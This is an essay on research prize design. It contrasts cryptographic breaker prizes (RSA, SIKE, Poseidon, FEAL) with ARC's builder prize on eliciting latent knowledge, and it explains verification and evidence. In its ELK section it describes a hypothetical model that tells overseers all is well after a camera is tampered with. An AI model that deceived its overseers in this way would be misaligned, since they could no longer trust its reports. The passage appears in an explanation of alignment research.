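# Paying breakers or paying builders: prize design for testing security and alignment claims

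## What breaker prizes and builder prizes pay for

A research prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever produces a stated result. Sponsors who want to find out whether something deserves trust, such as a cipher or a way of training an artificial intelligence system, have used two opposite designs. A *breaker prize* pays for showing that a fixed, published *target* fails. The target is the scheme, model or claim that the sponsor invites people to attack. A *builder prize* pays for proposing something meant to work. The RSA Factoring Challenge, which RSA Data Security opened in 1991, was a breaker prize in which contestants earned cash by splitting large published numbers into their prime factors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a builder prize in 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK),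 the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows.

### Schemes, breaks and alignment assumptions

A cryptographic *scheme* is a set of procedures for doing something securely when others may try to interfere, such as keeping a message secret or signing a document so that nobody else can forge the signature. The procedures are usually public, and the protection rests on a secret number, the key. Bruce Schneier's *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) explains that *cryptanalysis*, the search for weaknesses in such schemes, assumes the attacker knows everything except that secret. In the RSA scheme, the public part includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the public part to encrypt a message, and anyone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. The scheme is protected because, as MathWorld's *RSA Number* describes, multiplying two large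 primes is trivial, while recovering them from the product can be extremely difficult. Even with small numbers, multiplying 61 by 53 is easier than working back from 3,233 to its factors. When the product has six hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but nobody has publicly recovered the primes from an RSA number of that size.

Whether a scheme has been broken depends on how its security was defined beforehand. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, the cryptographer Moni Naor divides such a definition into two parts, the attacker's access to the system and the event that counts as failure. The usual definition for digital signatures lets the attacker ask for valid signatures on messages of his choice, and the scheme fails if he then produces a valid signature on any message the owner never signed. A *break* is a demonstration that an attacker with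 the permitted access and realistic computing resources can cause that failure.

Working cryptanalysts use the word "break" more broadly. Schneier counts everything from a complete break, which defeats the scheme in a reasonable amount of time, to a theoretical break, which has no operational use but shows that the scheme is weaker than its designers advertised. Prize rules cover only part of this range, and Schneier complained that most contests choose that part arbitrarily. A result can therefore earn nothing even if every cryptanalyst would call it a break.

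Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The corresponding notion here is an *alignment assumption*, a claim that a safety argument about an AI system relies on, for example that a certain training method yields honest answers. ARC asks for honesty only on "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will record, and someone has disconnected the camera and substituted a convincing fake picture. The model's internal calculations reflect the tampering, but a person watching the screen sees nothing odd. If training rewarded answers that looked right to people, the model may have learned to answer as that person would, in which case it will report that all is well and the assumption is false.

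A *counterexample* is a described situation in which a proposed method would fail. It does roughly what a break does for a cipher, except that nobody has to build the model or stage the tampering. ARC asks only for a concrete account of how the world could be. It concedes that such situations may not come up in practice, but it wants a strategy for which it cannot think of any counterexample.

### One failing case against every case

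Let S stand for a scheme or a training strategy, and x for a case that might defeat it. The two kinds of contestant then have to establish claims of different logical form:

- Breaker: for this fixed S, there is an x on which S fails.
- Builder: there is an S such that, for every x, S works on x.

A builder needs both an S and a claim about all cases. The sponsor of a breaker prize makes the same kind of claim about its own target and invites the public to refute it, which a breaker can do with one case.

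In cryptography the "cases" are, strictly speaking, attackers. Naor states the assumption that factoring is hard using three parameters, n, t and ε. The assumption is that if N is chosen at random from the products of two n-bit primes (primes n binary digits long), no algorithm running within time t finds the two primes with probability greater than ε. One algorithm that does better refutes it. Sponsors usually don't want to receive algorithms, so they publish a *challenge instance*, which is one concrete example of the scheme, often weakened, such as a single number shorter than those in real use. Naor calls the general idea falsification by challenge. If the assumption is false, somebody should be able to solve the published challenge with about the effort that breaking the assumption takes.

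Publishing a single number does not quite achieve this. Suppose one in a million numbers of the right form were easy to factor. Anyone who needed the odds of a successful attack to stay well below one in a million would have to consider the assumption false. Yet the sponsor's randomly chosen number would almost certainly not be an easy one, so the person who discovered the weakness would win nothing. Naor's remedy is to let one challenge cover many numbers. The sponsor publishes a required output and a hash function, which turns a long number into a scrambled string only slightly shorter than the number, and accepts the factors of any suitable N that yields that output. Because the string is nearly as long as the number, nobody can expect to hit the required output by multiplying random primes. The solver can, however, list the numbers that yield it and search for one that is easy to factor,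 while the judge still checks a single answer.

A contestant can also solve a challenge without contradicting the formal assumption it tests. Naor notes that a challenge does not verify running time, so a contestant with far more computing power than the designer allowed for can solve it by brute force.

Builder prizes leave a wider gap between the claim and what the sponsor pays for. No judge can check every x, so the sponsor has to pay for something weaker than a solution. ARC paid for strategies that handled every counterexample it had described so far, which replaces "for every x" with "for every x on this list". It told contestants that they did not need to solve the problem in the worst case. The top prize of $50,000 was open to a new proposal that took a new idea to break, so a strategy could win it even after ARC had found the case that defeats it.

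### The cost of checking a claim

When the German mathematician Jens Franke announced the factors of RSA-576, one of the prize numbers, MathWorld (2003) printed the two 87-digit primes, which any reader with suitable software can multiply to check the result. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and claimed that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number left over from the long-closed challenge. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that one division confirms the claim. Lu had said almost nothing about his method at that stage, but nobody needed to know it to check the answer. The challenge rules, which Burt Kaliski (1991) posted on behalf of RSA Data Security in *RSA factoring challenge*, had already made the method an optional field in the report.

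Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the computation needed to find the factors at about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), which Lu valued at roughly $414,000. Checking them takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

Easy checking also helps with unsubstantiated claims. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the widely used variant with 2,048-bit numbers. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) found no public proof and reported that the largest publicly verifiable factorisation was of an 896-bit number. The old challenge list includes a 2,048-bit number, and anyone able to factor it could prove it by publishing the two primes, without revealing the method.

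These advantages come partly from factoring itself, which is an unusually convenient target. Naor classifies assumptions by how much work it takes to verify that someone has refuted them. Factoring belongs to the best class, "efficiently falsifiable", meaning that the judge's work hardly grows even when the weakness is very rare. The assumption behind RSA itself, that nobody can decrypt a random message without the primes, is only "falsifiable". If a weakness affects a fraction ε of instances, the judge must prepare about 1/ε separate instances to have a good chance of including a weak one. The hashing remedy does not work here, because a decrypted message, unlike a pair of prime factors, does not show that N had the proper form.

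Security claims about signature schemes and ordinary block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size chunks, are harder still to judge. An attacker may query these systems and choose each query based on earlier answers, so a sponsor can't publish a fixed challenge in advance. As far as Naor can tell, the judge has to run the attacker's program repeatedly, for as long as the attack lasts. He calls the assumption that such a system is secure "somewhat falsifiable".

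For some assumptions, even a break is hard to check. A zero-knowledge proof is a conversation that convinces a verifier of some fact without revealing anything else. By definition, for every way the verifier might behave, there must be a program, called the simulator, that could have produced an indistinguishable conversation without the prover's help. To break such a scheme, a contestant must exhibit a verifier behaviour for which no simulator exists. The contestant can easily submit the behaviour, but the judge must then establish that every candidate simulator fails, which is as open-ended as checking a solution. A break is easy to verify when the failing case settles the matter by itself, with no further search.

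A builder's submission almost never has this property. To check it, the judge must look for an x that defeats it. Finding one settles the question, but a failed search shows only that these people found nothing in the time they spent, so the judge has no clear point at which to stop. When the United States government held a public competition to choose a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), Schneier expected the analysis of the fifteen candidates to take several years.

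No search is needed if the builder supplies a proof that S works in every case, because the judge can check the proof. Cryptographers' proofs, however, are usually conditional. Naor observes that for almost any interesting task, cryptographers must assume that some computation is hard, since complexity theory cannot yet prove it, and that a typical security proof shows that either the scheme is secure or assumption A is false. The doubt is then about A rather than the scheme, which helps when A is easier to test. Naor recommends proofs that rest a hard-to-test scheme on an efficiently falsifiable assumption. A sponsor could then offer a breaker prize for refuting the assumption on which the builder's proof rests.

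ELK offered no comparable shortcut in 2022. ARC warned contestants that the rules of the game were not fully precise. Contestants could also dispute a counterexample, unlike a factorisation, by arguing that the situation it described was impossible or inconsistent, and someone then had to judge the argument.

### Who does what

The two designs hand the same jobs to different people. Kaliski and ARC assigned them as follows.

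| Role | Breaker prize: RSA Factoring Challenge, 1991 rules | Builder prize: ELK contest, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies what is under test | The sponsor, which publishes lists of numbers | The contestants, who submit training strategies |
| Who attacks it | Outsiders; the sponsor's employees and their relatives cannot enter | The organiser, which looks for counterexamples; contestants may also attack their own proposals |
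| Who judges | The sponsor, as sole arbiter, with an automatic check of reported factors | The organiser, at its discretion |
| Who receives the money | The first to report a factorisation, with up to three awards per list each quarter and the largest for the smallest number | Proposers whose strategies survive the listed counterexamples; some awards also go to proposals that bring a new counterexample |

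The sponsor makes the final decision in both kinds of prize, but its judgement carries different weight. RSA Data Security could decide between rival claimants or change the rules, but it could not change whether two primes multiplied to a number on its list. ARC tested a strategy by judging whether it needed a new counterexample.

### Bug bounties and benchmark prizes

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws in a product it maintains. Like a breaker prize, it pays people who break things, but the product keeps changing as the company repairs reported flaws, adds features and releases new versions. Each report therefore concerns the software as it was at the time, and a year without reports is not evidence against any single fixed S. This arrangement suits a company that wants to repair its product. A breaker prize keeps its target fixed. RSA-260 was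 the same number in 2026 as in 1991, so every attempt to factor it in those thirty-five years addressed the same question.

A benchmark prize rewards builders for the best score on a set of test tasks. The judge can check an entry easily, by running the test, because the entry doesn't have to work "for every x". A system that fails on one task in twenty may well take first place. ARC's list was also finite, like a benchmark's tasks, but a strategy had to survive every counterexample on it, and ARC could add to the list whenever somebody thought of a new case.

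Some prizes combine features of these types. Schneier and his colleagues offered $10,000 for the best negative comments on Twofish, a cipher they had designed, and deliberately did not define a winning result. As in a breaker prize, the target was fixed and the money went to attackers. But the prize was for the best attack, as a benchmark prize is for the best score, so someone could win it without breaking Twofish.

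## Prizes for breaking a fixed cryptographic scheme

RSA Data Security, Microsoft and the Ethereum Foundation have each paid people to break a cryptographic scheme. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds research for the Ethereum blockchain, offered its prizes while it was still deciding whether to rely on the scheme, so its programme also shows how a sponsor acts on the results.

### The RSA Factoring Challenge

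RSA Data Security wanted to encourage research into how hard factoring is in practice. According to MathWorld, the results could also help RSA users decide how long their keys should be. Someone choosing a key length needs to know roughly how large a number can feasibly be factored, and a single challenge number can't show that. The company published a series of numbers to factor, from 100 to 500 decimal digits in steps of ten, and set the prizes by a complicated formula. It later withdrew the prizes for the numbers still unfactored and offered fixed cash prizes for a new set. It named the new numbers by their length in binary rather than decimal digits, which is why RSA-640, with 193 decimal digits, is smaller than RSA-200.

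Contestants won two of the fixed prizes. Franke announced the factors of RSA-576, which carried a prize of $10,000, in December 2003. His group factored RSA-640, for $20,000, in November 2005. The same group had factored RSA-200, a larger number that no longer carried a prize, six months earlier.

The company closed the challenge in 2007, but people kept factoring its numbers. In January 2010 the mathematician Thorsten Kleinjung announced the factors of RSA-768, whose prize the company had withdrawn. Sieving, the main stage of the computation, had taken about 1,500 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Other teams factored RSA-704 in 2012 and RSA-250 in February 2020, also with no prize.

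Lu set a new record by factoring RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online catalogue of notable primes. The previous record was RSA-250, and one of the researchers who had factored it told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to cost about three times as much. Lu won no prize, though he put the cost of his computation at about twenty times the larger of the two fixed prizes that contestants had won.

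RSA-260 has 862 binary digits. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort with current factoring algorithms. The 896-bit factorisation that Rzeczpospolita later reported is still far short of 2,048 bits.

### Microsoft's SIKE challenge

SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) was a scheme that let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in the competition that NIST, the US standards institute, was holding to choose such schemes. Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered money for breaking two "toy" instances, $IKEp182 and $IKEp217. The number in each name is the length in bits of the prime used in the scheme's arithmetic. The full-size versions use primes of 434 to 751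 bits. Microsoft generated both toy instances during a recorded talk at a NIST conference on 9 June 2021 and published the source code used to generate them.

Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed $5,000 for the smaller SIKE instance on 28 August 2021. The larger one remained unbroken for thirteen months, until Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven claimed $50,000 for it on 22 July 2022. They published their attack eight days later. NIST had just advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition.

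In SIKE, each party takes a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends, along with where the walk sends certain points. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) describes how the attack uses this extra information to find one party's secret, a number that can be written as a string of base-3 digits. The attacker guesses the first few digits and checks them with a test, derived from a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, that almost always distinguishes a right guess from a wrong one. He then moves on to the next digits. A secret of 100 digits has 3^100 possible values, but the attacker typically needs only a couple of hundred tests because he guesses just a few digits at a time.

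This is why the attack did not stop at toy instances. Castryck and Decru released their code, and NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* compares its running times with those of a faster version that NCC Group helped to develop:

| Instance | Original code | NCC Group's version |
|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 (the $50,000 instance) | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 (lowest full-size level) | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
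| SIKEp503 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 (highest level) | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 hours |

The 62-minute attack ran on a single core of an old Intel server chip, according to Communications of the ACM. Sutherland, also using one core, solved the prize instance in under five minutes. The prime at the highest security level was about three and a half times as long as the one in the prize instance, and the original code took about two hundred times as long to break it, whereas a designer would have wanted the attack to become impossible.

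Microsoft's money does not seem to have prompted the research. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Decru was trying to generalise the scheme to improve another kind of cryptography. That project failed, but it gave him an idea for an attack, which he took to Castryck, his former doctoral adviser. Castryck recalled that the attack took a day or two once they had seen that Kani's theorem applied, and he said they had killed one of their favourite systems. Quanta's account never mentions the prize. The two men did collect it, so the money may have influenced when they finished or what they tested first.

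### What Poseidon contestants had to find

A hash function turns data of any length into a short output. Anyone can compute the output, but nobody should be able to find an input that gives a chosen output (a *preimage*) or two inputs that give the same output (a *collision*). Poseidon is a hash function designed for use inside zero-knowledge proofs and similar proofs that a computation was done correctly. These proofs usually use arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime, whereas standard hash functions such as SHA-256 operate on individual bits. According to Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, proving one SHA-256 step takes tens of thousands of elementary constraints, compared with hundreds for Poseidon.

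Poseidon keeps a row of t numbers and repeats a simple step called a *round*. Each round adds fixed constants to the numbers, raises all or one of them to a small power d (3, 5 or 7), and multiplies the row by a matrix so that every number affects the others. A *full round* applies the power to all t numbers, while a *partial round* applies it to only one, which takes less computation to prove. A standard version over the 31-bit prime KoalaBear has t = 16, d = 3, eight full rounds and twenty partial rounds.

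The main attacks on the scheme are algebraic. The attacker treats the input as unknown, writes the output as a polynomial in the unknowns, and looks for values that make the polynomial zero. Each round multiplies the polynomial's degree by d, so when d is 3, two rounds give degree 9 and twenty-eight give 3^28, about 23 trillion. Designers choose enough rounds to make solving the polynomial infeasible. To make a challenge instance solvable, the Foundation used fewer rounds.

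For most of the bounties, contestants had to find a *partial preimage* of zero, meaning an input with zeros in one or two chosen positions that produces an output with zeros in the same positions. Cryptanalysts call this the CICO problem, for "constrained input, constrained output". With two positions and 31-bit numbers, blind guessing would take about 2^62 attempts, so a contestant who solves it in much less time has exploited the function's structure.

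### The 2025 bounty

The Ethereum Foundation launched the programme in November 2024 with a $500,000 fund for bounties, awards for papers on theoretical attacks, and research grants (International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR, 2024). The Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026) explains the motive. It calls Poseidon a promising candidate for Ethereum's base layer and says that enough evidence of its security was needed before it could be deployed there.

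Dmitry Khovratovich, who helped to run the programme and is one of Poseidon's designers, told a workshop that the budget had passed $1.5 million by May 2026 (Khovratovich, 2026, *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026*). That figure is a ceiling, and the Foundation has not published the total it paid out. Khovratovich also said that the designers took no part in decisions on bounties and grants. The grant terms barred the designers from applying.

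The *Bounty program for Poseidon Hash Initiative* set out four ladders. Poseidon-256 used the original design, and the other three used Poseidon2, a faster successor from 2023. Each cell below gives the number of full rounds plus partial rounds, followed by what happened before the bounty closed on 1 December 2025.

| Rung and prize | Poseidon-256 | Poseidon-64 | Poseidon-31, KoalaBear | Poseidon-31, Mersenne |
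|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bit, $4,000 | 6 + 8, claimed 9 Dec 2024 | 6 + 7, claimed 23 Apr 2025 | 4 + 1, claimed 30 Nov 2024 | 4 + 0, claimed |
| 28-bit, $6,000 | 6 + 9, claimed 31 Dec 2024 | 6 + 8, claimed 27 Apr 2025 | 4 + 3, claimed 29 Nov 2024 | 4 + 1, claimed |
| 32-bit, $10,000 | 6 + 11, unclaimed | 6 + 10, claimed 24 May 2025 | 6 + 4, claimed 5 Dec 2024 | 6 + 1, claimed |
| 40-bit, $15,000 | 6 + 16, unclaimed | 6 + 13, unclaimed | no such rung | 6 + 4, claimed 5 Nov 2025 |

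Khovratovich's slides, which he had an AI assistant generate, leave out the middle two Mersenne rungs, so the sums for those rungs in the Mersenne column are inferred from the other columns. The slides also date the first claim to 29 November 2025. That can't be right, because *Solving CICO-2 bounty instances of Poseidon* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2025) had already presented solutions to the first three rungs in March 2025. A later paper, *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026), reports that the Foundation confirmed all three as eligible.

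The bit labels are also imprecise. An instance with exactly 24-bit security would fall to about 2^24 operations, but the Foundation estimated that the fastest known attacks on its 24-bit instances would take between 2^31 and 2^37 operations.

Bak's team, based mostly at French research institutes, solved the first three rungs on both 31-bit ladders and the first two on Poseidon-256, though another team had already solved the first of those two. It solved none on Poseidon-64, where other contestants solved three rungs in the spring of 2025. Around then, Zhao and Ding (2025) published a faster way to solve equations in one unknown and applied it to the challenges. When the bounty closed, three rungs worth $40,000 remained unsolved.

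### The collision prize

For the collision prize, the Foundation kept the full number of rounds and made the goal easier instead. Contestants had to find two different inputs whose outputs under Poseidon1 (the programme's name for the original design) agree in the first q numbers. The prize was due to stay open until January 2029.

| Matching output numbers (q) | Prize | Status in May 2026 | Generic search |
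|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32,000 | claimed 6 April 2026 | about 2^46 hashes |
| 4 | $64,000 | open | about 2^62 |
| 5 | $128,000 | open | about 2^77 |
| 6 | $256,000 | open | about 2^93 |
| 7 | $512,000 | open | about 2^108 |

The last column uses the fact that, for any hash function with an n-bit output, about 2^(n/2) random hashes are enough to find two that agree. Three 31-bit numbers make 93 bits, so a collision takes about 2^46 hashes, which is a large but feasible computation. A contestant could therefore win the first tier without finding any flaw in Poseidon. Khovratovich read the claim as showing that the problem is tractable for small q, which is true of any hash function with such a short output. Each further tier doubles the prize but multiplies the number of hashes this search needs by about 46,000, so a winner at the upper tiers would almost certainly need to find a real weakness.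 Khovratovich counts a match in seven numbers as a full collision.

### Round skipping and the end of Poseidon2

The attack that moved the programme off Poseidon2 appeared in February 2026 in the paper *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026), which improved a technique called round skipping. If the attacker chooses the input so that, after the first round, every number that depends on the unknown x is a constant times (x + c)^5, he can write the rest of the calculation in terms of y = (x + c)^5. The first round then no longer adds to the degree, which falls by a factor of five. Once he has solved for y, he works backwards to x.

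The number of rounds the attacker can skip depends on the matrix. Poseidon1 uses an MDS matrix, which mixes as thoroughly as any matrix can, so a change in a few positions spreads at once to many others. Poseidon2's designers wanted multiplication to take less computation, so they replaced it with a matrix built from blocks of four positions. This matrix mixes the positions within each old block, then forms each new block by summing all the results, with the block's own result counted twice. *Round skips for Poseidon* (Rodríguez García, 2026) shows that if the attacker adds some X to one block and subtracts the same X from another, the two contributions cancel in every other block. The change stays in the original two blocks, again with opposite signs. With suitable constants, it also keeps that form through the power step, because an odd power preserves a minus sign, so the attacker can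 repeat the cancellation in the next round.

For one recommended parameter set, Merz and Rodríguez García reduced the computation needed for algebraic collision attacks by a factor of 2^106. They say Poseidon2 still met its claimed security level, because its designers had left a large margin, and that repairing the weakness would not slow the function. The Foundation switched to Poseidon1 anyway. Rodríguez García, who has an obvious interest in the claim, says round skips were the main cause, but Khovratovich gives the same reason. The order of events is less clear, because Khovratovich's slides place a "Poseidon2 decision" at an internal retreat in October 2025, four months before the paper.

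It is uncertain whether the programme paid for this attack. Khovratovich presents it as a research paper and records no award for it. He lists ETH Zurich, where Merz works, for a grant to determine whether an attacker can skip three rounds of a design with an MDS matrix, but the Foundation opened those grants in May 2026, after the paper was out. A bounty may have paid for the attack. Rodríguez García demonstrates it on the 40-bit Mersenne instance, and somebody had claimed the $15,000 bounty for that instance the previous November, but Khovratovich's list does not name the claimant.

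The technique is more clearly connected to earlier prize money. The Ethereum Foundation's *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* (2021) offered $200,000 for attacks on several hash functions of this type. Bak and colleagues note that contestants in that first set of Poseidon challenges were already skipping one round.

The switch gave contestants a harder target. Khovratovich sketches a proof that nobody can skip four rounds of a design with an MDS matrix, though the three-round case remains open. The new 2026 ladder used six full rounds of Poseidon1 over KoalaBear. Someone claimed the $6,000 prize for six partial rounds on 10 April, and a solution for eight followed on 6 May. Ivezic reports another verified solution in July.

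### The pause of August 2026

The Foundation paused the collision prize on 1 August 2026. Twelve days later Justin Drake, one of its researchers, announced that it was abandoning Poseidon as the hash function for Ethereum's base layer in favour of an established one from the SHA or BLAKE families. The fullest account of both events is an article by Ivezic, a security consultant. It quotes no reason from the Foundation for the pause, but Ivezic infers that the prize's question no longer mattered to the Foundation's plans.

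One reason Drake gave for the move was that proof systems had improved so much that they no longer needed a specially designed hash function. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had estimated the planned system needed about 200,000 hashes per second. In June 2026 a prototype called Flock proved more than 660,000 BLAKE3 steps per second on ten cores of a laptop chip, although its developers do not recommend it for production. Drake added that Ethereum no longer had to wait years for cryptanalysis of Poseidon to mature, and he mentioned recent attacks on other schemes that AI systems had helped to find. He did not cite a break of Poseidon as a reason, as COIN360 (2026) also reported.

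The prize programme and the research around it had affected Ethereum's plans before the Foundation dropped Poseidon for reasons of speed. In February 2026 Buterin explained why he had opposed building Poseidon into Ethereum as a standard operation. The cryptanalysis programme had found security problems in Poseidon2 that would require either more rounds or a return to Poseidon1. If Ethereum had already added the operation, it would have been left maintaining something that nobody used.

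By then the programme had produced a good deal of evidence but no firm estimate of how much computation an attack on the full function would take. A grant-funded project, described in Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”*, found no sign of weakness in the parameters that matter most in practice, but found some others weaker than earlier analysis had predicted. In June, Sanso and Vitto (2026) published *Top Gun*, which presented a new way to keep the degree low in versions with fewer rounds and still described the recommended parameters as intact.

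The day before the pause, the programme received a collision in all sixteen output numbers of a 28-round Poseidon, though Ivezic does not connect the submission with the pause. Jo (2026), in *Midpoint Reset*, produced the collision by keeping the round constants fixed and designing a matrix to suit them. Vitto (2026), in *Slipway*, found a full-round partial preimage in a similar way. Both matrices pass the checks that Poseidon's designers prescribe, so the results matter to anyone who lets an untrusted party choose the matrix. They do not break the published instance, because both researchers replaced its matrix.

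Research on Poseidon continued without the collision prize. *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026, revised in October) reports attacks that reach 28 of 31 rounds, but only on versions with one initial full round instead of the standard's four.

### What a claimed break establishes

A correct solution proves that the challenge instance fails. Whether the full-size scheme fails too depends on how fast the work needed for the attack grows. For Castryck and Decru's attack, it grew slowly enough for the same program to break every version of SIKE within a day. Bak and colleagues' attack won bounties on small instances. For the bounties with two zero positions, its work grows roughly as d^(3(F−1)+2P), where F is the number of full rounds and P the number of partial ones. With d = 3, each extra partial round multiplies the work by nine. Bak and colleagues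 calculated that on KoalaBear with eight full and twenty partial rounds, their attack would need about 2^105 operations, far more than the 2^62 needed for blind guessing, which makes it useless against the full-size scheme.

A break also replaces an estimate of the computation an attack needs with a measurement, and the estimates were often poor. The Foundation had estimated 2^37 operations for the first Mersenne rung, but Bak's team needed about 2^19, which took a third of a second. On the third rung, the estimate was 2^45 and the attack took about 2^37.5, or forty hours on a thousand processor cores. The Foundation's estimate of 2^36 for the second Poseidon-256 rung was too low. The attack, which the team put at nearly 2^46, needed eight and a half days and 1.3 terabytes of memory. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 for decrypting a message protected by a 129-digit number. People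 widely believed that this would take millions of years, but volunteers with networked computers did it in 1994 by factoring the number.

The measured time for an attack is only an upper limit, since a better program may do the same job faster. NCC Group's version of the attack on SIKE cut the time to break the lowest full-size level from 62 minutes to ten.

Some breaks also yield a method that others can use. To break the 31-bit Poseidon instances, Bak and colleagues had to solve two equations in two unknowns. They combined the equations into a resultant, a polynomial in one unknown that is zero exactly where both equations can hold, and solved that first. The Foundation's security estimates for these instances had relied partly on Gröbner bases, a slower general-purpose tool. The work also suggested that partial rounds protect less well than full ones, which is useful to designers of similar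 functions. Bak and colleagues also won money in the same programme for solving the second Poseidon-256 rung, using techniques that were already known.

A sponsor can make it more likely that others learn from a break by requiring disclosure. Microsoft required a detailed account of the algorithms and computing resources behind each solution. In its 2021 rules, the Ethereum Foundation required a technical report within a month and public code. The RSA challenge made describing the method optional, so a contestant could collect the prize by submitting two prime numbers and keep a new factoring algorithm secret.

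## What an unclaimed prize says about security

When nobody claims a breaker prize, either the target is sound or it has a flaw that nobody found and reported. Sponsors of cracking contests usually want the public to conclude that the target is sound. Schneier argued in 1998 that an unclaimed prize does not support that conclusion, because most contests have arbitrary rules, nobody knows how much analysis took place, and prize money is a weak incentive.

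### The case against cracking contests

Schneier's example of arbitrary rules was a contest by Jaws Technologies, which published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the original text, but did not disclose its algorithm. Most academic cryptanalysts lack the skills to work out an undisclosed algorithm from a finished product, and Schneier, who found such work tedious, said they never bother. He named six systems, including the cipher on DVDs, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked. Some had been in wide use for years, but the lack of published attacks was no evidence of security because nobody had looked for any.

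The sponsor also doesn't know how much effort went into attacking the target. Schneier asked whether ten people who each spend a hundred hours on it add up to a thousand hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things. They may also not be competent. The sponsor sees only the entries, so a contest that nobody attempted looks the same as one in which a dozen experts tried and failed.

Schneier illustrated how little work a prize buys by assuming a conservative rate of $125 an hour for a competent cryptanalyst. At that rate, $10,000 pays for 80 hours, or two weeks, which he thought too short even to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for twenty weeks, which he still considered too short for a thorough job, and $1 million pays for about four years. These figures assume that the analyst is certain to collect, but he may find nothing, lose to a faster rival or face a sponsor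 who won't pay. If he has a one-in-five chance of collecting, the $10,000 prize justifies only 16 hours' work. He gets a better return from paid work or from studying a system on which he can publish a paper.

A mailing-list reply titled *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* adds a fourth reason. Some people who could win would keep quiet, because they could gain far more by waiting until the product shipped and then using what they had learned. This applies most when the target will later protect something valuable. A thief would gain little from the factors of a single challenge number but a great deal from a new factoring algorithm.

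### FEAL

Schneier's best example was FEAL, a fast block cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Cryptanalysts broke it repeatedly, yet nobody won NTT's prize for breaking it. He misdated the contest to the mid-1980s and wrongly recalled that contestants received only encrypted text. Miyaguchi (1990) set out the actual terms in *The FEAL-8 Cryptosystem and a Call for Attack*. NTT offered one million yen, between 20 August 1989 and 31 August 1991, for recovering secret keys of FEAL-8, the eight-round version. Contestants received 1,024 eight-byte blocks of ordinary text together with their encrypted form. Cryptanalysts call this *known plaintext*, because the attacker can see the messages but did not choose them.

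Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had already demonstrated an attack on FEAL-8 in March 1989. Miyaguchi, who had helped design the cipher, replied that the attack needed *chosen plaintext*, meaning messages that the attacker selects and somebody else encrypts, and that users could easily avoid these conditions. The contest rules reflected the same view. A contestant first had to find a key from known plaintext, then solve five more problems within 500 hours. He could choose the messages for these problems, but only if NTT combined each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, so he no longer controlled what entered the cipher. Orwant (1989) wrote in an online message that September that NTT had designed the final stage to exclude Shamir's method.

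Better attacks soon followed. Matsui (2012), in *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL*, lists one from 1990 that needed 10,000 chosen plaintexts and one from 1991 that needed 2,000. The first known-plaintext attack on the eight-round version in his list dates from 1992, after the deadline, and needed at least 2^15 blocks, thirty-two times as many as NTT had supplied. Cryptanalysts had shown that FEAL-8 was much weaker than a good cipher should be, but winning the prize required breaking it with 1,024 blocks that the contestant had not chosen.

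Even on that narrower question, the unclaimed prize was misleading. In *Efficient Implementations for Practical Linear Cryptanalysis and Its Application to FEAL-8X*, Sakikoyama, Todo and colleagues (2016) recovered FEAL-8X keys from 2^10 known plaintexts, the same number as in the old contest, in practical time and with a non-negligible chance of success. Two of the four authors worked for NTT. FEAL-8X has a longer key than FEAL-8, but otherwise differs only in how it derives the numbers used in each round from that key. FEAL-8 was therefore probably open to a similar attack throughout the contest, though nobody yet had the method. Miyaguchi had written that NTT would go on using FEAL-8 because it expected no attack to succeed.

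### How much silence should change a belief

Schneier's argument shows that an unclaimed prize can be weak evidence. How weak depends on two numbers. Let s be the *prior*, the probability that the target is sound as judged before the prize opens. Let q be the *detection probability*, the chance that, if a flaw exists, somebody finds it, reports it and has the report accepted while the prize is open. A sound target goes unclaimed for certain, and a flawed one goes unclaimed with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the target is sound, given that nobody has claimed the prize, is

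s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − q)).

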